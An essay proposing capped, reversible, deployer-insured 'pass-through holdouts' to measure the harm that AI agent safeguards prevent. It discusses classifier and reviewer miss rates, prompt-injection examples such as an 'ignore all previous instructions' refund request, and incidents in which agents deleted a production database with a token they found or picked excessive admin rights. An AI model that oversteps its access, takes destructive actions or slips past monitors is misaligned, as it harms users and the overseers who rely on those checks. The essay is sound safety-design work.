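# Limiting pass-through holdouts to capped, reversible and deployer-insured agent actions

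## Why anyone would let a flagged agent action run

A pass-through holdout is an experiment on a safety system that blocks actions. The system lets through a small, randomly chosen share of the actions it would normally block, so that people can see what happens. The payments company Stripe used the method on card fraud in the 2010s. The proposal to use it on AI agents comes with four restrictions that keep the possible damage small. But an experiment limited to small, repairable losses may provide little evidence about large, permanent ones.

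OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines an AI agent as a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf with a good deal of independence. A language model decides what to do next and acts through tools, which are outside functions that look up a record, send an email or move money. Each use of a tool is a tool call. Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent, and a customer writes that an $80 pair of headphones never arrived. The agent looks up the order, concludes that the complaint is valid and prepares a call to the shop's refund function, but no money moves until that call runs.

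Before a proposed action runs, a safeguard checks it and can block it. The safeguard may be a classifier, a rule or a second model. OpenAI's guide gives an example in which a customer tells the agent to ignore all previous instructions and refund $1,000, and several checks screen the message before the agent can reach the refund function. The guide also advises developers to rate each tool as low, medium or high risk, based on factors such as whether its effects are reversible and how much money is involved. In the headphones example, suppose the customer's account is two days old and the safeguard gives the refund a high risk score. The safeguard then flags the refund, which normally means blocking it.

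### The missing outcome

If the customer was lying about the lost parcel, blocking the refund saved the shop $80. If the courier really did lose it, the block prevented no harm and left an honest customer out of pocket. In both cases the shop's log records only a proposed refund, a score and a refusal. After a thousand such blocks, the deployer (the organisation that runs the agent, sets its safeguards and holds its logs) knows that it withheld $80,000 in refunds, but not whether it prevented $80,000 of fraud or $800.

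The shop could sometimes investigate, for instance by asking the courier, but many blocked actions leave nothing to investigate. If a safeguard stops a coding agent from deleting a folder, the harm would have depended on whether anyone later needed the files. Since the folder is still there, nobody finds out whether deleting it would have done harm.

Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone gets to see. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the standard example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if the judge releases that defendant. Lenders likewise don't learn whether the applicants they turn down would have repaid.

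Agents add a complication because they act many times in a row and can respond to a refusal. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works through a toy episode of four steps, which a monitoring model gives risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30. The deployer let every step run and now wants to know whether a stricter gate would have prevented harm. A gate that stops the agent at any score above 0.94 would have stopped it at the third step. But if the log records only that harm occurred somewhere in the episode, the deployer can't tell whether stopping there would have prevented it, because the harm may have occurred at an earlier step. If the gate instead refuses the call but lets the agent try again, the deployer can't tell from the log what the agent would have done next, because no call in the log was refused.

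Zhao and colleagues fill the gap with sandbox reruns instead of a live experiment. They save the state of the sandbox, an isolated computing environment, at the point where the gate would step in, and rerun only those episodes from there. In their tests, a log of 7,200 episodes was not enough to determine whether either of two retry gates was acceptable. Adding the reruns was enough for both gates, and the results agreed with live runs while taking half the agent calls a live test would have needed. They start from logs because a live trial exposes users to the risk being assessed.

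That is a serious objection to any holdout, and where a sandbox can reproduce the harm it seems to me decisive.

A sandbox can show that a command deletes a folder, but not whether anyone wanted the folder or whether the buyer of the headphones was honest. Measuring harms that depend on facts outside the computer requires letting some of the flagged actions run.

### How Stripe measured the fraud it blocked

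Card fraud posed the same problem a decade ago. In a 2015 conference talk, *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Michael Manapat described Stripe's fraud model, which scored each payment and blocked those with high scores before any cardholder could dispute them. Stripe therefore could not observe which blocked payments would have been disputed. It also had fewer recorded fraud cases to train the next model on, and those were skewed towards the kinds the current model missed.

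Manapat gave the details in a version of the talk that InfoQ published in 2018. The model blocks all but a random 5% of the payments that score above 50. Stripe then waits, since a cardholder may take two months to notice a fraudulent charge. Manapat invented the figures below, which are for a million payments.

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Payments allowed to run | 900,000 | 5,000 |
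| Fraud observed | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Weight of each observed case | 1 | 20 |
| Estimated fraud | 10,000 | 80,000 |

Each high-scoring payment had a 0.05 chance of running, so each one that ran represents 1/0.05 = 20 similar payments, and the 4,000 observed frauds become an estimated 80,000. Precision, the share of would-be blocks that are fraud, is 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%. Recall, the share of all fraud that the rule catches, is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. The table also shows the downside of measuring this way, which is that 4,000 frauds went through that the rule would have stopped.

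The weighting does not require everyone to face the same odds. Write p(x) for the pass-through probability, the chance fixed in advance that a flagged action with features x will run, and h for the harm it does if it runs. The estimate of the total harm that all the flagged actions would have done is

Σ h / p(x), summed over the actions that ran.

An action enters the sum with probability p(x) and then counts for h / p(x), so on average it contributes exactly h. This works only where p(x) is above zero, because weighting can't correct for a kind of action that never runs.

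Manapat preferred to vary the odds by score, letting through many payments at 51, fewer at 80, and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at 100. The model's predictions are uncertain near the threshold, so outcomes there are informative, whereas a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraud and letting it run mostly wastes money. In the talk, Manapat imagines a risk team that grants $10,000 a month for fraud losses incurred on purpose, and asks where to spend it. The drawback is that a payment let through at odds of one in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, so Stripe's estimates jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the 90-day window over which it computed them.

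Repeated attempts also caused trouble, because the weighting assumes independent cases and a thief whose card fails will try it again, perhaps ten times. Manapat's remedy was to randomise whole checkout sessions, so that either every payment in a session runs or none does. An agent that looks for another route after a refusal creates the same problem, so a deployer would probably have to randomise whole tasks.

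This evidence is old and comes from payments. Leela Senthil Nathan's *Train, Evaluate, Repeat* suggests that counterfactual evaluation was still one of the main problems in Stripe's fraud work in 2018, but neither speaker was discussing agents. Card fraud is also unusually convenient to study, because a bad payment has a known monetary value and a dispute usually reveals it within weeks. Even so, the question of who bears the cost has to be settled, because in Manapat's account of ordinary fraud the merchant bears the loss.

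### How developers test agent safeguards in 2026

The developers of the best-known coding agents assess their safeguards without a holdout. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a feature that sends requests to act outside its sandbox to a second agent for approval, instead of to the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the feature with a snapshot of 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing agent, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex continued in a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

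The snapshot doesn't show whether any of the seven would have done harm. Codex found another way in four cases, which shows that it could manage without the original action, not that the action was dangerous. To measure safety, Trębacz and colleagues use synthetic data, arguing that ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent overreached and 99.3% of those in which planted text had hijacked it, and it reached 96.1% on a separate monitoring benchmark. These figures measure recall on dangers specified in advance, not how often such dangers arise in real use or how much damage they would do.

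The snapshot also suggests that a holdout would be slow. If 5% of denied actions were allowed through, Stripe's illustrative rate, seven denials per 10,000 actions would yield one passed action in roughly 29,000. Matching the 5,000 passed payments in the table would take about 143 million actions. Trębacz and colleagues note that the ratios vary with the setting, but a deployer with modest traffic would wait a long time.

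Anthropic's equivalent for its coding agent, Claude Code, is auto mode, in which a classifier checks riskier tool calls before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach, or about nine actions. The sample is small because each case requires the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. Anthropic drew the cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or a later check had flagged it, so the test excludes any overreach that neither caught.

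A much larger experiment followed in August, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did nothing dangerous. The testers caught 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier blocked 800 that testers had approved, testers caught 6 that the classifier allowed, and 110 got past both. Testers also tired, catching about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

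This is good evidence that the classifier recognises dangerous commands better than a person clicking through prompts. It also weakens one of OpenAI's measures. Trębacz and colleagues judge how well their reviewer avoids needless interruptions by comparing its decisions with what users approved, and users evidently approve a great deal. But nothing dangerous could run in the experiment, so there were no losses to count. The researchers also gave each tester one dangerous command, so we can't infer from the result how many a working developer would meet in a month. Anthropic separately had a model grade the harm in real sessions, but those grades cover only what happened, not what the blocked actions would have done.

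Some deployers come closer to a holdout by running a new safeguard without letting it block. *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, from AWS's documentation for its agent platform, describes a setting in which a policy checks every tool call and records those it would have stopped. The calls still run unless another policy intervenes. In effect, every flagged call has a pass-through probability of one during the trial and zero once the deployer turns on enforcement. No calls are selected at random, and the metrics count changed decisions, not harm. *Owner-Harm* (2026) reports a similar trial of a safeguard named Nous, covering 30,204 calls over more than 11 days. Nous flagged 157 calls that the existing rules had let through. The evidence that these were harmful comes from the developer, who reviewed a sample of them with Nous's verdicts in view.

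Researchers have explored related ideas. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval systems in a test harness that rolls back any command they block. *From Relevance to Execution Utility* (2026) randomly overrides a gate's refusals to learn whether the skipped calls would have been useful, but only in simulation. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes auditing a sample of the candidates a gate suppresses, with known probabilities, which is essentially a pass-through holdout. As of early December 2026, no deployer appears to have reported a randomised pass-through holdout on agent actions. The idea combines practices from other fields, chiefly card fraud, and nobody has yet shown that they work together.

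### The four conditions

The restricted version of the proposal lets a flagged action into the holdout only if it meets four conditions.

1. The deployer sets a cap, in advance, on the loss that one passed action, one user's passed actions and the whole experiment may cause.
2. The deployer can undo the action after it has run.
3. The deployer pays for any damage that the action does, whoever suffers it.
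4. The deployer tells users about the experiment before any action taken on their behalf can enter it.

A flagged action that meets all four conditions is eligible and has some chance of running. For every other flagged action, p(x) is zero and the safeguard blocks it as before.

These conditions rule out most of the actions that a good safeguard flags. Trębacz and colleagues built their reviewer to stop serious or hard-to-reverse harm, and Anthropic aims its classifier at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. The $80 refund may qualify, if the shop can get the money back from a customer who turns out to have lied. Deleting a production database does not qualify, so the sample will include no such deletions, whatever p(x) is chosen for refunds.

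## Capping severity and money at risk

An $80 refund and the deletion of a production database differ mainly in how much they could cost, and the first of the four conditions is a rule based on that difference. To state the rule, a deployer has to distinguish four quantities. The probability of harm is the chance that an action does damage, and severity is how bad the damage would be. The expected loss combines the two into the average cost of the action if it ran many times. The worst credible loss is the most the action could cost in any outcome the deployer can't rule out.

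Two invented actions show why the worst credible loss matters as well as the expected loss. The first is an $80 refund to a customer who is as likely to be lying as not. Its expected loss is $40 and its worst credible loss is $80. In the second, a coding agent deletes a folder that looks abandoned but has a one in 1,000 chance of holding the only copy of work that would cost $40,000 to redo. The expected loss is also $40, but the worst credible loss is $40,000.

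A cap on expected loss would treat these two actions alike. If 1,890 actions of each kind ran, each set would cost $75,600 on average. The refunds would almost certainly come within a few thousand dollars of that, but the deletions would have about a 15% chance of costing nothing and a 12% chance of costing $160,000 or more.

Capping the expected loss is also circular, because it depends on the probability of harm, which the holdout is supposed to measure. If one in 100 abandoned-looking folders matters, rather than one in 1,000, the expected loss per deletion is $400, and the deployer learns this only after the files are gone. The worst credible loss doesn't depend on the probability, so a deployer can cap it without knowing how likely harm is.

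Nobody can price every conceivable chain of accidents, such as a refund that sets off a bug that wipes the shop's accounts, but a deployer should leave an outcome out of the cap only when something specific prevents it. Leaving it out because it seems unlikely would make the cap depend on the probability again.

### The eligibility rule

Write w(x) for the worst credible loss of a flagged action with features x, c for the cap on one action, and F for a set of forbidden classes of action. The pass-through probability is then

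p(x) = 0 if w(x) > c or x is in F,

p(x) = p otherwise.

The rule uses a single p for simplicity, though a deployer could vary it with the safeguard's score, as Manapat preferred.

The forbidden classes are for actions whose loss nobody can price with confidence. For example, sending a customer's medical file to the wrong address moves no money, and any dollar figure for the harm would be close to arbitrary. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes an accounting system for the losses that groups of agents can cause, which can keep separate accounts for money, lost data, downtime and legal exposure when these can't be converted to one unit. A holdout can avoid this difficulty by excluding such actions. Actions the deployer can't classify also belong in the forbidden classes, as do changes to the safeguard, its logs or the agent's own permissions, because those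 changes could remove the cap.

A South African consumer lender used almost the same rule in 2004, in an experiment that Karlan and Zinman designed to measure the effects of relaxing lending standards (*Expanding Credit Access*, 2008). Loan officers rejected 1,492 first-time applicants and sorted them into 705 "egregious" cases, with problems such as suspected fraud or a very poor credit history, and 787 marginal ones. The egregious cases had no chance of approval. Software randomly selected marginal applicants for officers to approve, with probability 0.50 for those in the better credit score group and 0.25 for those in the worse group. The median loan was $127.

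The lender learned nothing about the 705, but it did learn that the extra loans were profitable. J-PAL's *Small Individual Loans and Mental Health in South Africa* notes that they earned much less than ordinary loans.

The officers' pay depended partly on how their loans performed, and they lent to only 53% of the applicants the software marked for approval. An agent's action may likewise be blocked after the random draw allows it, for example by a bank's own fraud check, so the deployer has to record which actions ran as well as which ones the draw allowed.

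The size of the loan capped what the lender could lose, apart from its running costs, but not what the borrower could lose. The median loan equalled 40% of the median borrower's gross monthly income, at an annual rate of 200%, and the lender didn't tell applicants that chance had played a part in its decisions. On average, applicants in the approval group kept their jobs more often and went hungry less, but they also reported more depression and stress. For an agent, w(x) has to include losses to users and outsiders, whoever pays for them.

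### Caps per action, per user and per experiment

Suppose the shop's agent grows to take a million actions a day. The safeguard flags 700 of them, and 420 of those are eligible. That share is high, and a coding agent's would be far lower, but it is plausible where most flags concern small refunds. The cap on each action is $100. These figures are invented, though the flag rate matches the one in OpenAI's snapshot of Codex.

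| | Per day | In 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000,000 | 90,000,000 |
| Flagged | 700 | 63,000 |
| Eligible | 420 | 37,800 |
| Passed, at p = 0.05 | 21 | 1,890 |
| Most that the passed actions can lose | $2,100 | $189,000 |

The $189,000 is a true maximum only if at most 1,890 actions run and none loses more than $100. Each eligible action has an independent 5% chance of being selected, so the 90-day total will typically differ from 1,890 by about 40, but the deployer can easily cap it by ending the experiment at 1,890 actions. Most of this section is about limiting each action's loss to $100.

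A limit on losses across the whole experiment still allows all the losses to fall on one user. With a cap of $200 per user, a user leaves the holdout after two passes, because each pass could cost $100. If each flagged request has a 5% chance of passing, a thief who makes 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. The per-user cap limits how much the thief can take this way with one account, but the thief can open more accounts.

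Some agents try again after a refusal, so the deployer may randomise whole tasks instead of single actions. One draw can then release several actions. Five $80 refunds in one task put $400 at risk, so the $100 cap has to apply to the whole task.

Arizona law sets caps of this kind for its fintech sandbox, a trial scheme in which firms offer financial products without the usual state licence. Under the Arizona Legislature's *41-5605. Scope*, a firm testing a money-transfer service may handle up to $2,500 per transaction and $25,000 per consumer, for up to 10,000 consumers over 24 months. The attorney general may raise these limits to $15,000 per transaction, $50,000 per consumer and 17,500 consumers for a firm that shows it has adequate capital and risk management.

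The section sets no dollar limit for the test as a whole, and multiplying the ordinary limits gives $250 million. Most transfers arrive, so this figure is turnover rather than loss, but it shows that modest-looking caps can add up to a large sum without an overall limit.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) simulated a refund agent in five customer-service scenarios. With no restriction, the mean loss was $302. A fixed cap on single actions reduced it only to $287 while leaving the agent about three-quarters of its authority to act. A loss budget that left the agent slightly more authority cut the mean loss to $147. The simulator is deterministic and also charges for refusing legitimate requests, so these amounts are a poor guide to a real shop's losses. The comparison does suggest that capping single actions leaves much of the loss in place.

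### When small losses arrive together

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated this problem with fifty purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and their company could tolerate $250,000 of unrecovered losses in a day. When a supplier's price jumped, it made sense for every agent to buy immediately. Each order stayed within its own limit, but the total exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a thousand agents, the factor was 48.

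Mohammadi and Bindschaedler also looked for shared triggers in 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks. In one benchmark, agents working on different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, and on average 84% of them took the same outside action. Twenty-one passes in a day may therefore be much closer to one event than to 21 independent events.

A total based on worst-case losses holds even if passes fail together. If each of the 1,890 passes can lose at most $100, together they can lose at most $189,000. Totals based on likely losses are less reliable. The simulated accounting system charged each order at the 95th percentile of its loss, which was 52% of its value, and kept every run within the limit as long as the charges were right. When a shared shock cut the share of money the company could recover from 75% to 25%, losses broke the limit in 59% of runs while the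 accounts still showed a safe balance.

Even adding up each action's worst-case loss underestimates the total when actions do more damage together than separately. For example, three actions that each delete one of a file's three copies do almost no harm individually but together destroy the file. A deployer can handle the obvious cases by letting through only one action per file, account or database until that action's outcome is known.

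### Spending less than the maximum

A deployer may not want to set aside $189,000. A budget of $50,000 would cover the loss if one pass in five is a fraudulent $80 refund (about $30,000), but not if two in five are (about $60,000).

Stopping passes once observed losses reach the budget can still overshoot it, because losses take time to appear. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, a circuit breaker of this kind finished 3% over the limit when loss data arrived immediately, and at 2.2 times the limit when the data arrived late. Suppose fraudulent refunds take two months to surface, as Manapat allowed for card disputes. At 21 passes a day, about 1,260 passes would have unknown outcomes at any time, with up to $126,000 at stake.

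Their alternative is to reserve the money first. Here, the deployer would deduct $100 from the budget before each pass and, once the outcome is known, return whatever the action didn't lose. A $50,000 budget can then support 500 unresolved passes at a time, or about eight a day if each takes 60 days to resolve. This limit lowers the pass-through probability from 5% to about 2%, with some loss of precision. The rate has to fall further as confirmed losses use up the budget.

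Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, instead accept a small chance of exceeding a loss budget during a phased release, in which a company gives a new feature to a growing random share of its users. The company sets the budget and δ, the highest chance of exceeding it that the company will accept. Before each stage, the algorithm estimates the feature's effect from the results so far. It then admits as many users as it can, up to half, while keeping the risk of exceeding the budget within that stage's share of δ. If δ is 5% and the company divides it evenly over ten stages, each stage may carry a risk of about 0.5%.

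In simulations with that tolerance, only about 1.2% of releases exceeded the budget. As Li and colleagues expected, the control failed when the feature became more harmful at every stage, because each estimate was based on earlier, less harmful stages. A thief who learns to exploit a holdout would cause the same kind of rising harm.

A deployer could borrow the idea by starting at a pass-through probability of 1% and raising it as outcomes come in, although a two-month delay leaves little time for this in a 90-day experiment. The method also assumes that users' outcomes don't affect one another, and it relies on the averages and variances of past results, which can't be used to predict a kind of loss that hasn't happened yet. A deployer could therefore use it to help decide how many capped actions to pass, but would still need the cap on each one.

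### When the severity estimate is wrong

Someone has to estimate w(x) before the action runs, and the estimate may come from the same model that raised the flag. An accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, shows how wrong such an estimate can be.

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command. Within nine seconds, that command deleted the production database and the backups stored on the same volume.

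The agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's account of its own mistake is weak evidence of what caused it, but a reviewing model could easily have made the same guess, because the task was in staging and the volume had the same name in staging and production (Aquino, 2026, *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*).

PocketOS was not running a holdout, but the eligibility rule can be applied to the deletion command. If the worst loss is estimated from the agent's task, it is the cost of rebuilding some test data, perhaps less than $100, and the deletion passes the cap. But the token could destroy much more, and an estimate that counts all of it gives the deletion a pass-through probability of zero. The estimate should start with everything the token could destroy, and be lowered only where a technical limit rules out the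 larger loss, not on the basis of what the agent seems to intend.

The damage also spread beyond the company. The next day was a Saturday, and rental firms had customers at the counter whose bookings they couldn't see. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway eventually recovered the database, but the recovery came too late for that Saturday's bookings.

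The Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, July 2026) describes an agent running Claude Opus 5 that, like the one at PocketOS, mistook a production environment for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data.

A few such errors would far exceed the loss budget. If one pass in 1,000 carries a hidden loss of $500,000, an experiment with 1,890 passes would include about two of them on average, for an expected loss of $945,000 against a stated maximum of $189,000. The rule also tends to select these errors, because it admits actions with low estimated losses, including dangerous actions whose losses somebody has underestimated.

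Anthropic had a model grade harm in real Claude Code sessions on a 0–10 scale, which might help cap severity. A 0 is a fully reversible action in the local workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. Deleting rows from a production database is a 7, and leaking a company's entire source code is a 10. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had selected for review, 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval.

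But the model graded these sessions afterwards. Going by the scale's examples, the PocketOS deletion rates at least a 7 in hindsight, while a reviewer who believed the agent was deleting test data would have rated it near the bottom. A deployer also can't add the scores into a budget, because a 7 isn't necessarily seven times as severe as a 1. The scale is more useful for checking the cap afterwards. If any passed action is rated a 7, the estimates of w(x) are unsound and the experiment should stop.

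### What enforces a cap

A spending limit at the payment provider prevents losses above that limit, even if the agent, the safeguard and the deployer have all misjudged the action. Only this kind of limit can justify the $189,000, because a severity score merely predicts the loss.

Credentials can work in the same way. Crane's company had created its token to manage web domains, but the token could also delete volumes. Crane complains that Railway offered no way to restrict tokens. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project and environment, but concedes that Railway's token-creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. On either account, a token that worked only in staging would have prevented the deletion.

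However, the agent had found that token rather than been given it. The worst credible loss therefore depends on every credential the agent can reach, including any it can obtain for itself. Anthropic reports that one of its own agents, asked to set up read-only access to billing, chose a role with full administrative control, but the classifier caught the mismatch.

Some controls that sound like strict enforcement depend on a classifier's predictions. Anthropic's hard denies cover categories of action that its classifier should never approve, notably sending code or secrets to outsiders. In Anthropic's documentation, a hard deny overrides every exception and the user's stated wishes, whereas an explicit request can clear a soft deny. A user who wants to run a hard-denied action has to leave auto mode or run it by hand. But both kinds of deny are prose instructions to the classifier, so a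 hard deny works only if the classifier recognises the action. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, the classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards.

Hard denies are a sensible starting list for F, but they need to be backed by a more reliable control. Claude Code has separate permission rules that block an action before the classifier sees it, and Anthropic stresses that the program enforces these rules, not the model. These rules can still miss actions. For example, a rule requiring human approval for commands that begin with "git push", which uploads code, does not catch the same upload when the agent puts an option between the two words.

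Codex poses a further difficulty because its reviewing agent reviews only requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this review as "not a deterministic security guarantee". A holdout would let through requests that the reviewer had denied, and running them would mean lifting the sandbox's limits for those actions. So the deployer would need a second limit outside the sandbox, such as a credential that can't access production.

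The code also has to enforce the limits that a deployer declares. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) present a system that enforces spending ceilings during an agent's attempts as well as between them. When they checked their own work, they found six cases where they had declared a limit but nothing enforced it. A deployer can run the same check before the holdout starts by sending a $101 test refund and confirming that it fails.

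The shop could use a separate payment credential that only the holdout can use and the agent never sees. The payment provider would refuse any refund above, say, $90, which leaves $10 for fees, and would close the credential after 1,890 refunds. An $80 refund stays within that cap even if the safeguard has completely misjudged the customer. Deletions are harder to cap this way. A credential can confine the agent to one folder, but no payment provider knows what the folder is worth, so the deployer still has to estimate its value or keep a copy.

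## Reversible actions and compensating transactions

The second condition for entering the holdout is that an action must be reversible. Keeping a copy of a folder makes its deletion easier to undo, but a copy alone is not enough. Suppose an agent deletes a shared folder on Monday, a colleague creates a new one with the same name on Tuesday, and the deployer restores Monday's copy on Wednesday. If the restore overwrites the colleague's files, it may do more damage than the deletion did.

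An action is reversible if the deployer can restore the prior state exactly, before anyone outside has seen or relied on the change. Turning on a setting is usually reversible because the deployer can turn it off again. An action is compensable if nobody can undo it but a further action can offset its effects, except for a limited part. For example, a traveller who cancels a plane ticket gets the fare back minus a fee. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo it or offset its effects, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file.

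Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use nearly the same division to study users who change their instructions while an agent is working. They point out that once a compensable action has run, even clever planning can't avoid the burden of offsetting it. This follows from the definitions, but it means that a deployer who wants to make recovery less burdensome has to change the tools, for instance by adding a cancellation function, because a better model won't help.

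### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring a state exactly.

1. Someone recorded the prior state in full, in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The actor can already write that state back, without anyone else stepping in.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log may record every detail of a deleted customer account without giving the agent any way to recreate it. A wrong price on a website is easy to record and correct, but correcting it doesn't undo a purchase that a customer has already made at that price.

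Waghmare and Sufi built five classes, R0 to R4, from these requirements. Each class describes a call that succeeds as requested, so the scheme does not cover tools that malfunction. They then labelled 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

| Class | When it applies | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
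| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act without asking | 333 (62.1%) |
| R1, restorable | The call meets all three requirements | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort; also covers changes to access and credentials | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
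| R4, irreversible | The call discloses something, or destroys something nobody can recover or offset | Never act autonomously | 115 (21.5%) |

R1, R2 and R4 correspond to reversible, compensable and irreversible actions. R3 falls between compensable and irreversible, but the deployer should treat it as irreversible in a holdout, because the deployer can't promise recovery or limit its cost. The policy for R2, a budget approved in advance, is already close to a capped holdout.

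Most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that change something, 115 (57%) are in R4 and 49 (24%) are in R1 or R2. These are shares of tools, so they don't measure how often agents call each one. The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance.

### How reliable the labels are

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings (51%) matched the draft label. Sufi rated 67 tools as harder to undo than the label suggested and six as easier.

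The disagreement was worst in R1, the class that matters most for a holdout. The sample included all 31 tools labelled R1, and Sufi kept one there, moving 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Of the 49 sampled tools labelled R1 or R2, Sufi placed 21 in those two classes, moved 26 to harder classes and left two unrated.

The check was not independent, because Sufi is a co-author and approved most of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them. Some of the disagreement also comes from an unsettled question about whether a change counts as seen by outsiders if it only triggers a notification. So the review doesn't establish which set of labels is right, but it does show that two reasonable readings of the same rules can disagree about nearly every tool in R1. A deployer therefore shouldn't pass an action based on either reading alone.

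Tools' own labels are no better for this purpose. MCP lets a toolmaker attach hints, such as whether a tool is read-only or destructive. When Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes, the result differed from the draft label for 118 of 481 tools. No combination of hints translates into R2, so the hints can't identify a compensable action. The translation also placed 14 of the 98 tools that the draft rates irreversible in R0 or R1.

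Tests of undoing are more informative than either kind of label. In one set, Waghmare and Sufi edited a file as an agent might, had a second writer change it afterwards, and then tried to undo the first edit in three ways. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file erased the second writer's work in all eight cases. The second method restores a file only if nobody has changed it since the agent did. It made no change in any of the eight cases, so both the later work and the agent's edit remained. A three-way merge, which compares the saved, edited and current versions, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one in the four cases where they were in different paragraphs. Where both edits were on the same line, it made no change.

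Similar problems appeared in Git, the version-control system most programmers use. The draft puts Git commits in R1, and the documented undo worked for an ordinary commit. But if a contributor had since added another commit, the same command removed the contributor's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place.

The test created a table in SQLite, a small database program, had someone else add a row, and undid the creation by dropping the table. This deleted the new row, but the database matched its original state exactly. A deployer who checks an undo only by comparing the system before the action and after the undo would count this as a success, so the check also has to confirm that later work survived.

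These are small, scripted tests with one writer acting at a time, so they show how an undo can fail but not how often it would fail in a working company.

### Searching for an undo before the call

A label on a tool can't account for every circumstance in which an agent might use it. An airline booking, for example, may be free to cancel today and impossible to cancel tomorrow. Before a call runs, the safeguard in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it, given the current state of the system.

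A person first writes down how each tool's effects can be undone, using five tiers:

- T1: another tool exactly reverses the effect.
- T2: another tool reverses it, but only while a stated condition holds.
- T3: another tool compensates for it at some loss.
- T4: the call uses something up irreversibly.
- T5: the call has an effect outside the system.

Each undo step gets a score between 0 and 1. A T1 or T2 step scores w, the author's confidence in the rule, except that a T2 step scores zero if its condition doesn't hold. A T3 step scores w × (1 − l), where l is the share of value that the author expects to lose. T4 and T5 steps score zero. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks any call that scores below 0.80.

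Suppose the author is 95% confident that cancelling a booking works. If the cancellation loses 10% of the value, the score is 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.86, and the booking goes ahead. If it loses 25%, the score is about 0.71 and POLAR blocks the booking.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service in three domains with six models. The average task reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models improved at airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the stronger models generally did worse. One model's reward on retail tasks fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The reward measures whether the agent completed its task, so it doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

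For a holdout, the proposed undo sequence is more useful than the score, because the deployer can try it on a test system before allowing the action. This test is needed because POLAR does not execute the sequence or simulate the state the call would leave behind.

### Compensating transactions

The idea of planning the repair in advance comes from databases. A long transaction ties up resources that shorter ones are waiting for. In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of shorter ones so that other work can run in between. The database guarantees that either the whole series completes or compensating transactions amend the part that ran.

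Write T₁, T₂ and so on for the steps, and C₁, C₂ for their compensating transactions. If T₃ fails, the full sequence is

T₁, T₂, C₂, C₁.

The compensations run in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. An agent that has booked a flight and then a hotel near the airport should cancel the hotel first.

Since each step finishes before the next one starts, other people can see its result and act on it. Compensation therefore can't guarantee that everything will be put back. *Sagas* describes compensation as amending a partial execution, which is a weaker goal than erasing it.

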